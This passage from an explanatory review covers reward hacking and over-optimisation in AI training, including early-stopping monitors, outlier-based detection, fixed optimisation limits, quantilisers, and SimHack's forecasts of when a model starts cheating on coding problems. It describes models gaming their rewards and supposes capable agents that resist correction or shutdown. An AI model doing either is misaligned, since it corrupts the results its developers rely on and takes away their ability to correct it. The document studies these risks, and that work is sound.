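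*EvalStop* (2026) monitors separate tests of the model's performance, ends the run after several declines in a row, and keeps the best saved version. It stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs by mistake, but the runs were simulated, with failures modelled on the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) look inside the reward model instead. They found that reward-hacked answers appear there as extreme outliers compared with answers from before reinforcement learning, so a rising share of outliers can serve as an alarm. They also penalise answers by their distance from normal ones, because they think the usual penalty restricts training too much.

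Similar methods can limit search after training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes systems that stop searching for high-scoring answers before the search reaches the point where the proxy becomes exploitable.

Stopping is harder once a system is acting in the world. Neth points out that stopping works only if the AI lets people switch it off, and that people may not know why things are getting worse. If the river falls during a drought, they could wrongly blame either the program or the weather.

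### The case for a fixed limit

Maier and colleagues argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that waiting for a warning is too risky for general-purpose AI. They first observe that training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, because the network has limited capacity, the data are incomplete and the search stops before finding the best solution. For example, a model trained to recognise insects in photographs may rely on the leaves behind them and fail when the background changes. The objective is also only a proxy for what developers want.

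Whether strong optimisation becomes harmful depends on how heavy-tailed this gap is. Developers can't measure that without a formal description of the true goal, so Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can know in advance how much optimisation is too much. They think it plausible that, by default, more optimisation does active harm. They expect a capable agent that fails in this way to resist correction, which could make the failure irreversible. They therefore want a limit in principle on optimisation, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity so that it can't improve past a certain point.

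The argument for caution is strong where failure would be irreversible, because people couldn't learn from the failure and try again. But the mathematical results behind it cover particular families of distributions, and applying them to general-purpose AI requires a judgement about which case is likely. Imperfect training can also reduce risk as well as add to it, since a model that doesn't fully maximise its proxy may never reach the extremes where the proxy fails.

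Developers can also sometimes predict when training will lead a model to cheat often. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts at coding problems would be cheating. Their simulator tracks how likely the model is to solve each problem honestly, cheat or fail, and learns from past runs how a reward for one attempt changes behaviour on other problems. They fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then predicted results for eight new training set-ups with a 4-billion-parameter model. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same set-up.

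Deng and colleagues also used the simulator's forecasts to choose four orderings of the training problems. With these, the point where cheating took over came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Starting with easy problems and sampling more attempts at each problem both tended to make cheating take over earlier.

However, the researchers had planted the two loopholes themselves and could detect when the model used them. Maier and colleagues worry most about failures nobody has thought of, for which there are no past runs to learn from.

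### Setting a limit and keeping it

The same ignorance makes a fixed limit hard to set, because developers who can't estimate the breaking point can't tell whether their safety margin is large enough. Restricting capacity may not help much either, since Gao and colleagues found no more over-optimisation in the larger of the two language models they tested. A quantiliser at least makes the choice of limit explicit. If the base harm is 0.001 and people will accept an expected harm of 0.01, q must be at least 0.1. But both inputs are hard to know. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves its own version of the threshold for people to set, and raises the question of whether an agent could adjust it while learning.

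Limits also make systems less useful. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), developers who use a divergence penalty and train for long enough should expect to give up some average reward to get fewer bad outputs. That loss is worth accepting when the bad outputs are dangerous, but competitors may not accept it. Ackermann and colleagues report that several recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. That is reasonable where a rule can check the answer reliably, but it also suggests developers will abandon a limit once it holds back performance.

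Competition between AI systems could be harder to manage. Christiano's strategy-stealing argument assumes that AIs working for people can copy whatever a misaligned AI does to gain influence. A quantiliser that imitates people can't do this if people would almost never try the winning strategy. It might still be good enough for tasks that need only a modest improvement on human performance. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether any such task could decide this kind of contest, and says the question now mainly needs experiments.
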